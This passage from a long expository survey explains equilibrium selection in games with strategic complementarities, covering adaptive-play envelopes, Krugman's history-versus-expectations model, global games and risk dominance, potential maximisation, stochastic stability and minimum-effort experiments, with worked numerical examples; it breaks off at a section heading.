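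When one process stops, some players may still want to move the other way, but running the other process next always produces an equilibrium. After contagion down, nobody on high wants to leave. Contagion up then adds players to high, which makes high more attractive, so still nobody wants to leave. When it stops, nobody else wants to join.

Starting from x, contagion down stops at a profile D(x), and contagion up stops at a profile U(x). Going down and then up gives the equilibrium U(D(x)), and going up and then down gives the equilibrium D(U(x)). U(D(x)) is never above D(U(x)). Since D(x) is at or below x, U(D(x)) is at or below U(x). Applying contagion down to both preserves this ranking. It leaves U(D(x)) unchanged, because that is an equilibrium, and takes U(x) to D(U(x)). Neary calls the equilibria from U(D(x)) to D(U(x)) the equilibrium envelope of x.

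Every equilibrium that play can reach from x lies in the envelope. A player who is on high in D(x) prefers high even when everyone else is as low as in D(x), so play never falls below D(x). By the same reasoning, it never rises above U(x). Any equilibrium z that play reaches therefore lies between D(x) and U(x). Contagion up from D(x) cannot go above z, so U(D(x)) is at or below z. Likewise, D(U(x)) is at or above z. Play can reach both ends of the envelope because a series of ordinary best replies leads to each.

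The envelope can shrink as players revise, but it can never grow. Suppose one or more players revise at once, moving play from x to y. Since y is at or above D(x), contagion down from y stops at or above D(x), and contagion up from that point ends at least as high as it did from D(x). So the lower end of the envelope cannot fall, and likewise the upper end cannot rise. Each time the envelope shrinks, its two ends match in at least one more player's action, so it can shrink at most as many times as there are players and must eventually settle, even if play cycles for ever.

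If nobody wants to move down at the start, contagion down has no effect, and both orders lead to the same equilibrium, which is the only one in the envelope. This is the case when a technology starts with no users, and the only equilibrium within reach is then the least.

### A network where one move can settle the outcome

Neary's six-player network shows how much can depend on the order of moves from other starts. As before, players prefer high if more than 60 per cent of their neighbours are on it, and the links are 1–6, 6–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5. Besides all low and all high, there are two equilibria, one with only players 1 and 6 low and one with only players 4 and 5 low. Suppose play starts like this:

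| Player | Starts on | Neighbours on high | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1 of 1 | High |
| 2 | High | 2 of 3 | High |
| 3 | Low | 1 of 1 | High |
| 4 | High | 2 of 2 | High |
| 5 | High | 1 of 1 | High |
| 6 | High | 1 of 2 | Low |

Contagion up moves players 1 and 3 to high, which puts everyone on high. Contagion down moves player 6 to low, which leaves player 2 with one neighbour out of three on high. Player 2 then switches to low, followed by player 4 and then player 5, which puts everyone on low. The envelope therefore runs from the least equilibrium to the greatest and contains all four equilibria.

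If player 1 revises first, everyone ends up on high, because player 6 now has both neighbours on high and no longer wants to switch to low, and only player 3 still wants to move. If player 6 revises first, play can no longer reach all high. Player 3 can then switch to high, which gives the equilibrium where only 1 and 6 are low, or player 2 can switch to low, after which everyone ends up on low. If player 3 revises first, play can no longer reach all low, and the outcome depends on whether 1 or 6 goes next. If each player who wants to move is equally likely to move next, play ends with everyone on high half the time, with only 1 and 6 on low a third of the time, and with everyone on low a sixth of the time.

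Play never reaches the fourth equilibrium, in which only players 4 and 5 are on low, although it lies inside the envelope. Neither 4 nor 5 will switch to low until player 2 has, and player 2 switches only when players 3 and 6 are both on low. After that, 3 and 6 will each switch back to high only if player 2 is on high, and player 2 will switch back only if at least one of them is, so all three stay on low.

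This depends on the players moving one at a time. If players 1 and 6 revise together, then 2 and 6, then 2 and 4, and finally 3 and 5, play reaches the fourth equilibrium. The envelope bounds play in both cases, but which equilibria play can reach within it depends on whether players can revise together.

All but one of Neary's results extend, one of them with a mild qualification, to supermodular games in which best replies are unique and each player has any number of actions ranked in a single order. The exception is a theorem that if one equilibrium lies above another, the two are the ends of the envelope of some starting profile. Its proof relies on each player having only two actions, and Neary leaves the general case open.

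Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, had already found bounds on play that depend on where it starts, for players who reply simultaneously and may have many actions. In one example, two managers choose efforts between 0 and 1, and the team's output is the lower of the two. Each manager gains more from the output that extra effort adds than they lose by making the effort, but effort above the other's level adds nothing, so the best reply is always to match the other. If they start at 0.4 and 0.6, they swap efforts forever. Milgrom and Roberts's bounds on adaptive play are 0 and 1 here, which exclude nothing, while Olszewski's are 0.4 and 0.6.

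### Players who look ahead

So far, players have responded to what others are doing or have done. But someone choosing a technology for several years also cares what others will be using next year. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman 1989, published in a journal in 1991) argues that this undermines the usual argument that the starting point decides the outcome. Economists since Alfred Marshall had assumed that workers and capital move gradually towards whatever pays best now. But if they move only gradually, moving must be costly, so people will consider future pay before they move. Future pay depends on where others will move, so a belief about the outcome may bring it about.

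Krugman's model has two sectors. The first always pays a wage of 1. The second pays more as more people work in it, from below 1 when it is empty to above 1 when everyone works there. Everyone working in the first sector is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone working in the second. If people looked only at current wages, the outcome would depend on whether the second sector started above or below the size at which it pays exactly 1.

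When people look ahead, there may be a range of starting points, which Krugman calls the overlap, from which the economy can go either way depending on what they expect. Let r be the interest rate, β the amount by which the second sector's wage rises with each extra unit of labour, and γ the speed at which labour moves for a given gain. Let l be the distance of the second sector's employment from the balancing size, and q the value of having a worker there rather than in the first sector. Then l changes at the rate γq, and q at the rate rq − βl. The solutions grow at rates ρ that satisfy ρ² − rρ + βγ = 0.

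If r² is greater than 4βγ, both rates are real. A path traced backwards from either equilibrium then approaches the balancing size without crossing it, so the starting point decides the outcome. If r² is less than 4βγ, the paths spiral around the balancing size. Some paths to a full second sector then begin below it, so an overlap exists. In Krugman's numerical example, with β equal to 1 and an interest rate of 10 per cent, the overlap appears once γ exceeds 0.0025. At 20 per cent, γ would have to exceed 0.01.

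History therefore determines the outcome if people care little about the future, if they gain little from being where others are, or if movement is slow enough for current wages to last. Outside the overlap, it does so regardless of these conditions. Inside the overlap, if moving is cheap enough, everyone might switch sectors every period because they expect everyone else to. Krugman credits Kiminori Matsuyama with first noticing the spirals. Matsuyama's 1991 article applied such reasoning to economic development, where a belief that others will move into manufacturing can be enough to start industrialisation.

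### Which expectations can fulfil themselves

Expectations alone cannot always move players from one equilibrium to another. Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008), in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, studied large populations in which each person must keep the same action until a chance to change it arrives at random. On a perfect-foresight path, everyone who gets a chance chooses the best action given how play will actually unfold. An equilibrium is globally accessible if, from every starting point, some perfect-foresight path leads to it. It is linearly absorbing if, from any starting point close to it, the only perfect-foresight path is the one on which everyone switches to it at their first chance.

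Suppose everyone in the three-level game is at 0 and expects each person to switch to 1 as soon as they can. Choosing 1 rather than 0 gains 3 against someone at 1 and loses 2 against someone at 0, so 1 is better than 0 if the share of others at 1 is above 2/5. Measure time so that the average wait for a chance to revise is 1, and let θ be the discount rate. The first person to choose can expect the share at 1 to average 1/(2 + θ) over the life of the commitment, with later moments counting for less. This average is close to 1/2 if people are patient, and it is above 2/5 if θ is below 1/2. In that case the first person switches, and everyone after that has even more reason to.

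The reverse expectation is not self-fulfilling. If everyone is at 1 and expects a general move to 0, the share still at 1 averages at least half over the period for which a person is committed to a choice. That is above 2/5, so the first person able to switch prefers to stay at 1.

The numbers are the same between 1 and 2, where choosing 1 rather than 2 gains 3 against someone at 1 and loses 2 against someone at 2. Expectations can therefore move patient players from either extremal equilibrium to the middle one, but not away from it. Oyama and colleagues prove a general version for supermodular games with a potential. If a single profile maximizes the potential, as the middle equilibrium does here, it is the only equilibrium that is both linearly absorbing and, when people are patient enough, globally accessible. In supermodular games, play that starts near this equilibrium still converges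 to it if people's forecasts are only rationalizable and may turn out to be wrong. Some games have no equilibrium with both properties. In a three-player example, more than one equilibrium is globally accessible, so players can leave each of them for another.

This weakens the case for the starting point but does not overturn it. Everyone staying at 0 for ever is also a perfect-foresight path, so foresight makes escape possible but does not guarantee it. Escape can also require a lot of patience. If people discount the future at 10 per cent a year, θ reaches 1/2 when commitments last five years on average, and with longer commitments nobody at 0 would join the move to 1. The least equilibrium is therefore a safer forecast for equipment that firms replace every ten years than for an app that people can change every month.

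### Norms and the people who overturn them

Even players who look ahead may have to rely on the past to judge what others are likely to do. In *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2015) model a society in which each person chooses High or Low once, then plays with someone from the previous generation and someone from the next. Two people who both choose High gain, a person who chooses High against Low loses, and Low always gives a payoff of zero. Some people are committed to one action whatever happens. People see only a noisy signal of the previous person's choice, but a few people are prominent, and all later generations see exactly what they chose.

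The game across generations has a greatest and a least equilibrium, and Acemoglu and Jackson concentrate on the greatest, in which people are most likely to choose High. Even in that equilibrium, people may inherit a norm of Low and keep to it. Suppose each player gains 1 if both choose High, a player who alone chooses High loses 2, and each person's encounters with the previous and next person matter equally. High is worth choosing if the chance that the previous person chose it and the chance that the next person will choose it have an average of at least 67 per cent. Suppose also that one person in ten is committed to High and one in ten to Low, and that even the strongest signal is only twice as likely after one action as after the other.

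After a prominent person has chosen Low and others have followed, the best possible signal raises the chance that the previous person chose High from 10 per cent to about 18. Even if the next person will choose High unless committed to Low, which makes the chance of High 90 per cent, the average of the two chances is only 54 per cent, so Low persists. After a prominent person has chosen High, the worst possible signal lowers the chance that the previous person chose High from 90 per cent to about 82. The average is then 86 per cent, so High persists. The two cases have the same payoffs and the same rule for selecting an equilibrium, and differ only in the last visible act. With these numbers, the norm changes only when a prominent person committed to the other action comes along.

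If the loss from being alone on High is only 1, the average needs to reach 50 per cent, and a prominent person can choose to break the Low norm. Suppose this person lives at least two generations after the last prominent one and receives a favourable signal, so that the chance the previous person chose High is above 10 per cent. The next person will see the prominent person's High for certain, will know that later generations see it too, and will follow unless committed to Low. The average is then above 50 per cent. An ordinary person with the same signal cannot count on this response, because the next person may mistake their High for Low.

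Acemoglu and Jackson's main example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the 1995 World Cup trophy. Their model gives a possible reason why such a gesture could change what people expected of each other, but the example is an interpretation of events, not a test of the model.

For some levels of risk, neither norm becomes permanent, and the influence of a prominent act fades. The first person after a prominent High knows that it was High. The second must allow for the chance that the first was committed to Low, and the third must also allow for the chance that the second saw a bad signal and chose Low. High becomes less common with each generation, and after a prominent Low it becomes more common. Play drifts towards a steady mixture of the two, although the proportions can still depend on which prominent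 act came last.

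## The case that small uncertainty decides, sometimes for a middle equilibrium

Players who know how a game began may still be unsure of its payoffs. An investor, for example, usually knows only roughly what a project will cost and what other investors think it will cost. In a game with strategic complementarities, even tiny doubts like these can remove every equilibrium but one. The remaining equilibrium may be the greatest, the least or one in between, and it may not be the one the players prefer.

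### Risk dominance

The surviving equilibrium is often the safer one by Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance, because players lose more by deviating from it than from the other equilibrium. In Aumann's example, a player who expects the other to choose A gets 7 from A and 0 from B, and so loses 7 by deviating. A player who expects the other to choose B gets 9 from B and 8 from A, and so loses only 1. The equilibrium at A is therefore risk-dominant, although both players prefer the one at B. When the two players have different payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating.

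In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. In Aumann's example, A gives such a player 7.5 on average and B gives 4.5, so A is risk-dominant.

For games with more players or actions, Morris, Rob and Shin introduced p-dominance in 1995. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player believes, with probability at least p, that all the others will play the equilibrium. A lower p means that players need less confidence in one another. In Aumann's example, A is a best reply for a player who believes the other will play A with probability at least 1/8, while the threshold for B is 7/8. The threshold may differ between players. For games with two players and two actions, Yildiz, in the lecture *Global Games*, calls an equilibrium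 risk-dominant if the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1.

### Ten players and an uncertain cost

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason rational players might choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. They proved that when a game with two players and two actions each has two strict equilibria, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant one as the errors vanish.

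Suppose ten players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets the number of other investors minus a cost c, and a player who doesn't gets 0. If c is between 0 and 9, everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. Each player gets 9 − c in the first and 0 in the second, so they all prefer the first. If c is below 0, investing is better even for a player who does it alone, and if c is above 9, it is worse even when everyone else invests.

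Now suppose that each player sees only a private estimate of c, with an independent error, and that before seeing it they regard all costs from well below 0 to well above 9 as equally likely. Suppose also that everyone invests if their estimate is below some cutoff. A player whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how it ranks among the ten, so the number of others with lower estimates, who will invest, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. The player therefore expects 4.5 others to invest on average, and is indifferent only if the cutoff is 4.5.

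When the errors are very small, everyone invests if the cost is below 4.5 and nobody does if it is above. At a cost of 5, each player would get 4 if they all invested. With errors of at most 0.1, every player knows that the cost is between 4.8 and 5.2, yet nobody invests.

Deleting dominated strategies leads to the same cutoff. A player who sees a cost below 0 invests whatever the others do. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. A player who sees 0.1 thinks each of the others has a 1 in 8 chance of having seen a cost below 0. This player expects at least 1.125 others to invest, which is far more than the cost, and so invests too. The same reasoning then applies to players who see slightly higher costs, and continues up to 4.5, where a player can expect only half of the others to invest. Similar reasoning starts from costs above 9, where nobody invests, and works down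 to 4.5.

Both chains need a starting point. If everyone knew that the cost could not exceed 9, the second chain could not begin, and both equilibria would survive for costs between 4.5 and 9.

Costs above 9 matter even though everyone can see that the cost is about 5, because it is not common knowledge that the cost is below 9. Everyone knows it, but common knowledge would also require everyone to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A player who sees 5 knows that the cost is at most 5.1. Another player may have seen 5.2, and so may think that the cost could be 5.3. Each further step in this reasoning adds 0.2, so after about twenty steps it reaches costs above 9.

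Morris and Shin (2000) argue in *Global Games* that players do not have to reason through all these steps. They can estimate the cost, suppose that every number of others investing is equally likely, and choose the best reply. This rule gives the equilibrium action at every estimate, even though the belief behind it is correct only at the cutoff.

The argument also works without uncertainty. Morris and Shin describe a version in which players are spread along a line and deal mainly with their neighbours, whose payoffs differ slightly from their own. In the units of the ten-player example, suppose the cost is above 4.5 everywhere and above 9 along one stretch of the line. Nobody on that stretch invests. Players just outside it have about half their neighbours on it, so they do not invest either. The same reasoning applies to the next players, and so on along the whole line, so even players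 who face a cost of 5 far from the expensive stretch do not invest.

### How the greatest and least equilibria meet

The proof relies on the extremal equilibria that it later removes. In the noisy game, a strategy assigns an action to every possible estimate, and one strategy is higher than another if it never assigns a lower action. The noisy game is supermodular under this order, so every strategy that survives the deletion of dominated strategies lies between the game's greatest and least equilibria.

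Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, uses a theorem by Van Zandt and Vives to describe the greatest and least equilibria of supermodular games with private information. The theorem applies when better news makes higher actions more attractive and leads a player to expect that the others have had better news too. In both equilibria, better news never leads a player to choose a lower action.

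In the ten-player example, better news means a lower estimate of the cost, so in both equilibria each player invests when their estimate is below some cutoff. Only a cutoff of 4.5 gives an equilibrium, so the two equilibria are the same. Milgrom and Roberts's limits on behaviour, which excluded nothing when everyone knew the cost, now allow only one strategy.

Less noise does not always leave a single equilibrium. In Vives's example, a large population decides whether to adopt a technology. Each adopter gets a benefit equal to the share of the population that adopts, and pays a private cost. Costs are normally distributed with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/4. The game has only one equilibrium when the correlation between different players' costs is above about 0.44 but below 1. With a lower correlation, players can still predict much of the others' behaviour from the known average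 cost, and there are three equilibria. With a correlation of exactly 1, everyone knows everyone else's cost, and the game again has several equilibria.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions. They assume that players are unsure of a single number θ, and that higher values of θ make higher actions more attractive. They also assume that the lowest action is dominant when θ is low enough, and the highest when θ is high enough.

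Their proof compares the greatest and least equilibria of the noisy game directly. In both, players switch to higher actions as their estimate of θ rises, and no switch comes at a higher estimate in the greatest equilibrium than in the least. Let d be the largest gap, across all players and switches, between the estimates at which a player makes the same switch in the two equilibria. Suppose the player with this gap switches at x in the greatest equilibrium and at x + d in the least. Since no gap is larger than d, the other players' switching points, relative to this player's estimate, are no lower in the greatest equilibrium than in the least.

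If all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, a player's beliefs about how far the others' estimates are from their own do not depend on the estimate. A player with estimate x therefore expects the others to act no higher than a player with estimate x + d expects them to, and expects θ to be lower by d. If the switch is only just worthwhile at x + d, it is not worthwhile at x unless d is zero, so the two equilibria must coincide. When some values of θ are more likely than others, the same argument holds in the limit as estimates become precise, because the values in the narrow range that a precise estimate allows are almost equally likely.

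### When the middle equilibrium survives

In the three-level game, suppose players also receive a subsidy of θ per level and see θ with a small error. A player about to switch from 0 to 1 thinks the other is equally likely to choose 0 or 1. Switching changes the payoff by θ − 2 or θ + 3, an average of θ + 0.5, so players switch when θ reaches −0.5. Similarly, switching from 1 to 2 changes the payoff by θ − 3 or θ + 2, an average of θ − 0.5, so players switch when θ reaches 0.5.

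The original game has no subsidy, so both players choose 1, the middle equilibrium, and get 6 each. They would play the greatest equilibrium if there were a subsidy slightly above 0.5, and the least if there were a tax slightly above 0.5, although in both cases all three equilibria would still exist if θ were common knowledge.

Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that splitting a game in this way is valid. If 1 is selected over 0 and over 2 in the smaller games, it is also selected in the whole game. They also proved that the selection depends only on the payoffs of the original game and the distribution of the errors. Making players unsure of a different feature of the game, such as a price instead of a subsidy, therefore doesn't change the result.

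p-dominance also favours the middle equilibrium. As in the case of players who look ahead, action 1 is worth choosing once the probability that the other player chooses it reaches 2/5. The middle equilibrium is therefore 0.4-dominant, whereas each of the other two requires a probability of 2/3. A player who thinks that the other is equally likely to choose 0 or 2 should choose neither of them, since both give 3.5 on average and 1 gives 4.5.

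The middle equilibrium also maximises the game's potential, whose changes match each player's gain from changing action:

| Own action | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are the payoffs after subtracting 0, 2 and 7 from the first, second and third columns. The subtraction doesn't change what a player gains by switching actions, but it removes the benefit a player gets from the other's higher action whatever they choose themselves. The potential is 3 at the least equilibrium, 4 at the middle one and 3 at the greatest. Players prefer the greatest equilibrium because of the benefits that the potential leaves out.

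In the ten-player example, we can calculate the potential by starting from 0, when nobody invests, and adding investors one at a time. The first gains 0 − c by investing, the second 1 − c, and so on up to 9 − c for the tenth, so the potential when everyone invests is 45 − 10c. The potential is therefore highest when everyone invests if c is below 4.5, and when nobody does if c is above 4.5. The numbers of other investors in this sum, from 0 to 9, are the same ones that a player at the cutoff thinks equally likely.

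A middle action can also change which extreme survives. Basteck and colleagues give an example in which three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm, with these payoffs:

| Own choice | Neither of the others lends | The others lend too little | The others lend enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secured loan | 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Unsecured loan | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |

The others lend enough if both lend and at least one of them does so without security. Suppose first that the firm does not offer secured loans. A lender who thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will lend expects 8/9 from lending, which is less than 1, so nobody lends.

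When secured loans are available, lenders choose a secured loan over no loan, because the same kind of belief gives the secured loan an average of 10/9. They choose an unsecured loan over a secured one, because the averages are 14/9 and 13/9. Everyone therefore makes an unsecured loan, which is the greatest equilibrium. Nobody uses the secured loan, but its availability makes an unsecured loan less risky.

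The number of players can matter too. Suppose a team's output depends on its least productive member. Raising the lowest effort by one unit is worth 1 to each player, and each unit of effort costs the player making it 0.2. Any level of effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Basteck and colleagues show that the highest level survives small uncertainty if the players' ratios of cost to benefit add up to less than 1, and the lowest does if they add up to more. Four players have a total of 0.8 and choose the highest effort, while six have a total of 1.2 and choose the lowest.

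### Robustness to other kinds of doubt

Global games add one kind of doubt, small errors in observing the payoffs. In 1997 Kajii and Morris proposed a stricter test, which covers every game with private information whose payoffs almost always match those of the original game. An equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if each of these games has an equilibrium in which the players almost always choose the actions of the original equilibrium.

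According to Morris and Shin's survey, one sufficient condition for robustness is that the equilibrium be p-dominant with probabilities that add up to no more than 1 across the players. The middle equilibrium of the three-level game meets this condition, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The condition is hard to meet in large groups. In the ten-player example with a cost of 4, each player must assign a probability of at least 4/9 to all the others investing, and the ten probabilities add up to more than 4. But Ui proved that an equilibrium that uniquely maximises a potential passes a slightly weaker test of robustness. This result covers joint investment at any cost below 4.5.

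If an equilibrium is robust, players choose it in any global game with a unique limit, whatever the distribution of the small errors. The converse is false. Basteck and colleagues point out that an equilibrium can be selected under every distribution of errors without being robust. Other games have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris found one whose only Nash equilibrium is not robust, even though every player would lose by deviating from it.

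Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) report that a monotone potential, a looser kind of potential, also guarantees the same selection for every distribution of errors. It must bound the players' incentives in the right direction but need not match them exactly. Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 that in almost all supermodular games with two actions, an equilibrium is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential.

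These results also fit what Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer found about patient players who look ahead. The two approaches make different assumptions about what players know, but both favour the equilibrium with the highest potential.

### Rare mistakes

Similar results can arise without uncertain payoffs if players occasionally make mistakes. In separate 1993 models by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young, players usually choose a best reply to what others are doing but sometimes choose at random. Mistakes eventually move players from any equilibrium to any other, but some of these moves require more mistakes than others. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend there in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer and rarer.

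In the ten-player example with a cost of 3.5, suppose nobody is investing. If four players invest by mistake, each of the others sees four investors and wants to join them. If everyone is investing, six must stop by mistake before any remaining investor wants to stop too. Joint investment therefore takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave, so it is the only stochastically stable equilibrium. The two directions take the same number of mistakes at a cost of 4.5, which is also the cutoff in the global game.

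In the three-level game, suppose a large population plays in random pairs. If everyone starts at 0, 1 becomes the best reply once slightly more than a third of the population chooses 2 by mistake. Likewise, if everyone starts at 2, 1 becomes the best reply once the same share chooses 0 by mistake. To move everyone away from 1, more than three fifths must make the same mistake. In the long run, players therefore spend almost all their time at the middle equilibrium.

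But the long run can take a very long time to arrive. If each of the ten players invests by mistake once in a hundred rounds, four of them do so in the same round about once in 500,000 rounds, which is more than 1,300 years at one round a day. For most practical purposes, the starting point would still decide the outcome.

Economists have also disagreed about whether rare mistakes lead play away from the extremes when everyone interacts with the whole group. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2004) describe the dispute in *Equilibrium Selection in Supermodular Games with Mean Payoff Technologies*. In 1997, Robles studied games in which players want to match a summary of the others' actions, and found that when the summary is the average, long-run play stays away from the extreme actions. In 2002, Hansen and Kaarbøe objected that this result depends on how players round an average that falls between two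 available actions, and that the choice of rounding rule can make any of the equilibria the only long-run outcome.

For example, suppose ten players choose whole numbers from 0 to 10, revise at random times and try to match the average of the others. If everyone is at 3 and one player moves to 10 by mistake, each of the others faces an average of about 3.8. They go up to 4 if they round to the nearest whole number, but stay at 3 if they round down. If players round to the nearest number, single mistakes can move play towards the middle but not far from it, so in the long run everyone chooses 4, 5 or 6. If they round down, play falls more easily than it rises, and the long-run choices are 0, 1 and 2. If they round up, the long-run choices are 8, 9 and 10.

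Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe partly resolved the dispute for strictly supermodular games with finitely many equilibria. If best replies rise continuously with the average and one equilibrium is clearly the hardest to dislodge by mistakes, that equilibrium is selected under any reasonable rounding rule, provided the available actions are close enough together and the population is large. In Robles's games, every action is an equilibrium, so a tiny change in the average can matter, and the rounding rule determines the direction. When there are gaps between the equilibria, a substantial share of players must make mistakes to cross them, so rounding makes little difference. This result makes the selection more reliable but does not imply that the selected equilibrium lies in the middle.

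### Does the answer depend on the errors?

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found that a global game can have a single equilibrium in the limit as errors shrink to zero, but that which equilibrium it is can depend on the distribution of the errors. Their example has two players and four actions. Carlsson had already found one with three players and two actions. Morris and Shin report the same dependence in a model of a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones. Which equilibrium survives depends on how accurate the large trader's information is relative to the small traders'.

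An economist who does not know the distribution of errors cannot make a firm prediction in such cases. But Basteck and colleagues show that the selection is the same for all distributions in two-player supermodular games where one player has only two actions. It is also the same in symmetric games with two players and three actions each, such as the three-level game, and in symmetric games with two actions and any number of players.

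The ten-player example belongs to the last group, even if some players have much better information than others. Players with different error distributions may need slightly different cutoffs. But for any two players, the probability that the second invests when the first is at their cutoff and the probability that the first invests when the second is at theirs add up to 1. Oyama uses this fact in the proof for two players. Ten players form 45 pairs, so the numbers of other investors they expect at their cutoffs add up to 45. Each player's cutoff equals the number they expect, and all the cutoffs converge to the same value as the errors vanish, so this value must be 4.5.

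A newer objection is that uniqueness depends on what players are unsure about. In the results of Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, all the uncertainty concerns one number, and higher values favour higher actions. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, studies two-player games in which each player sees the whole table of payoffs with small errors. With more than two actions, several equilibria may survive even as the errors vanish. With symmetric errors, only one survives if and only if the payoffs have a generalised ordinal potential, a function that rises whenever a player gains by changing action. The three-level game meets this condition because it has an exact potential.

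### Information that everyone shares

In the ten-player example, players knew little about the cost beyond their private estimates. Suppose the government also publishes a forecast, and the true cost is normally distributed around it. Morris and Shin analyse a game that is the same as the ten-player example apart from its units. If the forecast has a standard error of 1, each forecast leaves only one equilibrium as long as the private estimates have standard errors below about 0.38. If the forecast's standard error falls to 0.5, the private errors must be below about 0.1. Above these thresholds, some forecasts leave several equilibria.

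A forecast can also change which equilibrium survives. Suppose the standard errors are 1 for the forecast and 0.22 for the private estimates. After a forecast of 4, players invest if their best estimate of the cost, combining both sources, is below about 5.1. After a forecast of 5, they invest only if it is below about 3.9. A player whose best estimate is 4.5 therefore invests after the first forecast but not after the second. A player who thinks the cost is lower than forecast expects the others' estimates to be slightly closer to the forecast than their own. A high forecast therefore makes the player doubt that the others will invest, even if it barely changes the player's own estimate.

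This effect can persist even when both kinds of information become almost exact. Yildiz shows that if the private and public errors shrink at suitable relative speeds, changing the forecast can produce any cutoff. In the ten-player example, either equilibrium could then survive at any cost between 0 and 9.

Morris and Shin cite some indirect evidence that shared information matters in this way. Chwe found that advertisers paid more per viewer to reach the Super Bowl's very large audience when they were selling goods that people want more if others buy them too. Viewers of such an event know that many others have seen the same advertisement.

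Market prices are also a source of shared information, since they reflect what many investors know and are visible to all of them. In slides for *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) report the criticism, which they attribute to Atkeson and later authors, that prices can therefore restore multiple equilibria. In response, a draft of the paper gives two sufficient conditions for uniqueness that do not refer to the relative accuracy of public and private information.

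Uniqueness may also hold only at some times. Yildiz describes a model by Morris and Yildiz in which the return on investment changes over time, occasionally by a large amount, while differences between individual players' returns are rarely large. A player whose return changes sharply concludes that almost everyone's has changed. That player is unsure whether the others' returns are higher or lower than their own, as at the cutoff in a global game. If the change is large enough and favours the risk-dominant action, that action is the only one players can rationally choose.

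After a small change, players at intermediate returns may still have more than one equilibrium action. They can then keep investing because they invested before, or keep staying out because they stayed out before, until a large enough change moves them all to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

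## What people do in experiments

In the laboratory, experimenters choose the payoffs, so they know every equilibrium before anyone plays. If they also tell the players the payoffs, the players are unsure only about each other. Most experiments use games in which everyone prefers a high equilibrium, but choosing a high action lowers a player's payoff if others do not match it. The views on selection differ most sharply in these games.

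### Groups that depend on their weakest member

The best-known experiment comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In groups of 14 to 16, students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. For three of the seven levels, the payoffs in dollars were these:

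| Own effort | Group minimum is 1 | Group minimum is 4 | Group minimum is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

Economists call this the minimum-effort game. Raising effort by one level costs a player 10 cents. It earns the player 20 cents if everyone else has chosen a higher level than the player's current one, and nothing otherwise, so the game has increasing differences. It also has positive spillovers. A player's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others, so each of the seven levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The greatest equilibrium pays each player $1.30 and the least pays 70 cents. These equilibria are at the highest and lowest effort levels, so Milgrom and Roberts's limits on behaviour don't rule out any level.

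The students started out fairly optimistic. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31 per cent chose 7 in the first round and only 2 per cent chose 1. After each round they learned the group's minimum. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent had come down to 1, which was the most common choice in every group. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that when the experimenters then made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent were at 1 within five rounds.

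This result counts against payoff dominance. The students could see that the equilibrium at 7 was best for everyone, and they had just played it for several rounds. The rounds with free effort make it hard to attribute the result to confusion. They also support the argument from weak dominance, because every effort below 7 is weakly dominated when effort costs nothing. In the large groups, planning for the least equilibrium would have been right whenever effort was costly.

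The number of other players may explain why so few people kept choosing 7. Suppose a player compares 7 with 1 and thinks that each of the others will choose one of these two. Choosing 7 is better if the chance that all of the others choose 7 is more than one half. With one other player, that player must be more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but with fourteen others acting independently, each must be about 95 per cent likely to do so.

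Van Huyck and colleagues also had some of the same students play in pairs, with the payoffs unchanged. In the first round with changing partners, 37 per cent chose 7, although most of these students had just been choosing 1. Their efforts then showed no clear trend. When the students kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached 7 within seven rounds. A fixed partner changes the game, since a player can choose 7 for a round or two in the hope that the partner will follow. The fixed pairs therefore support payoff dominance, but only where players can influence what their partner does next.

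### What the potential predicts

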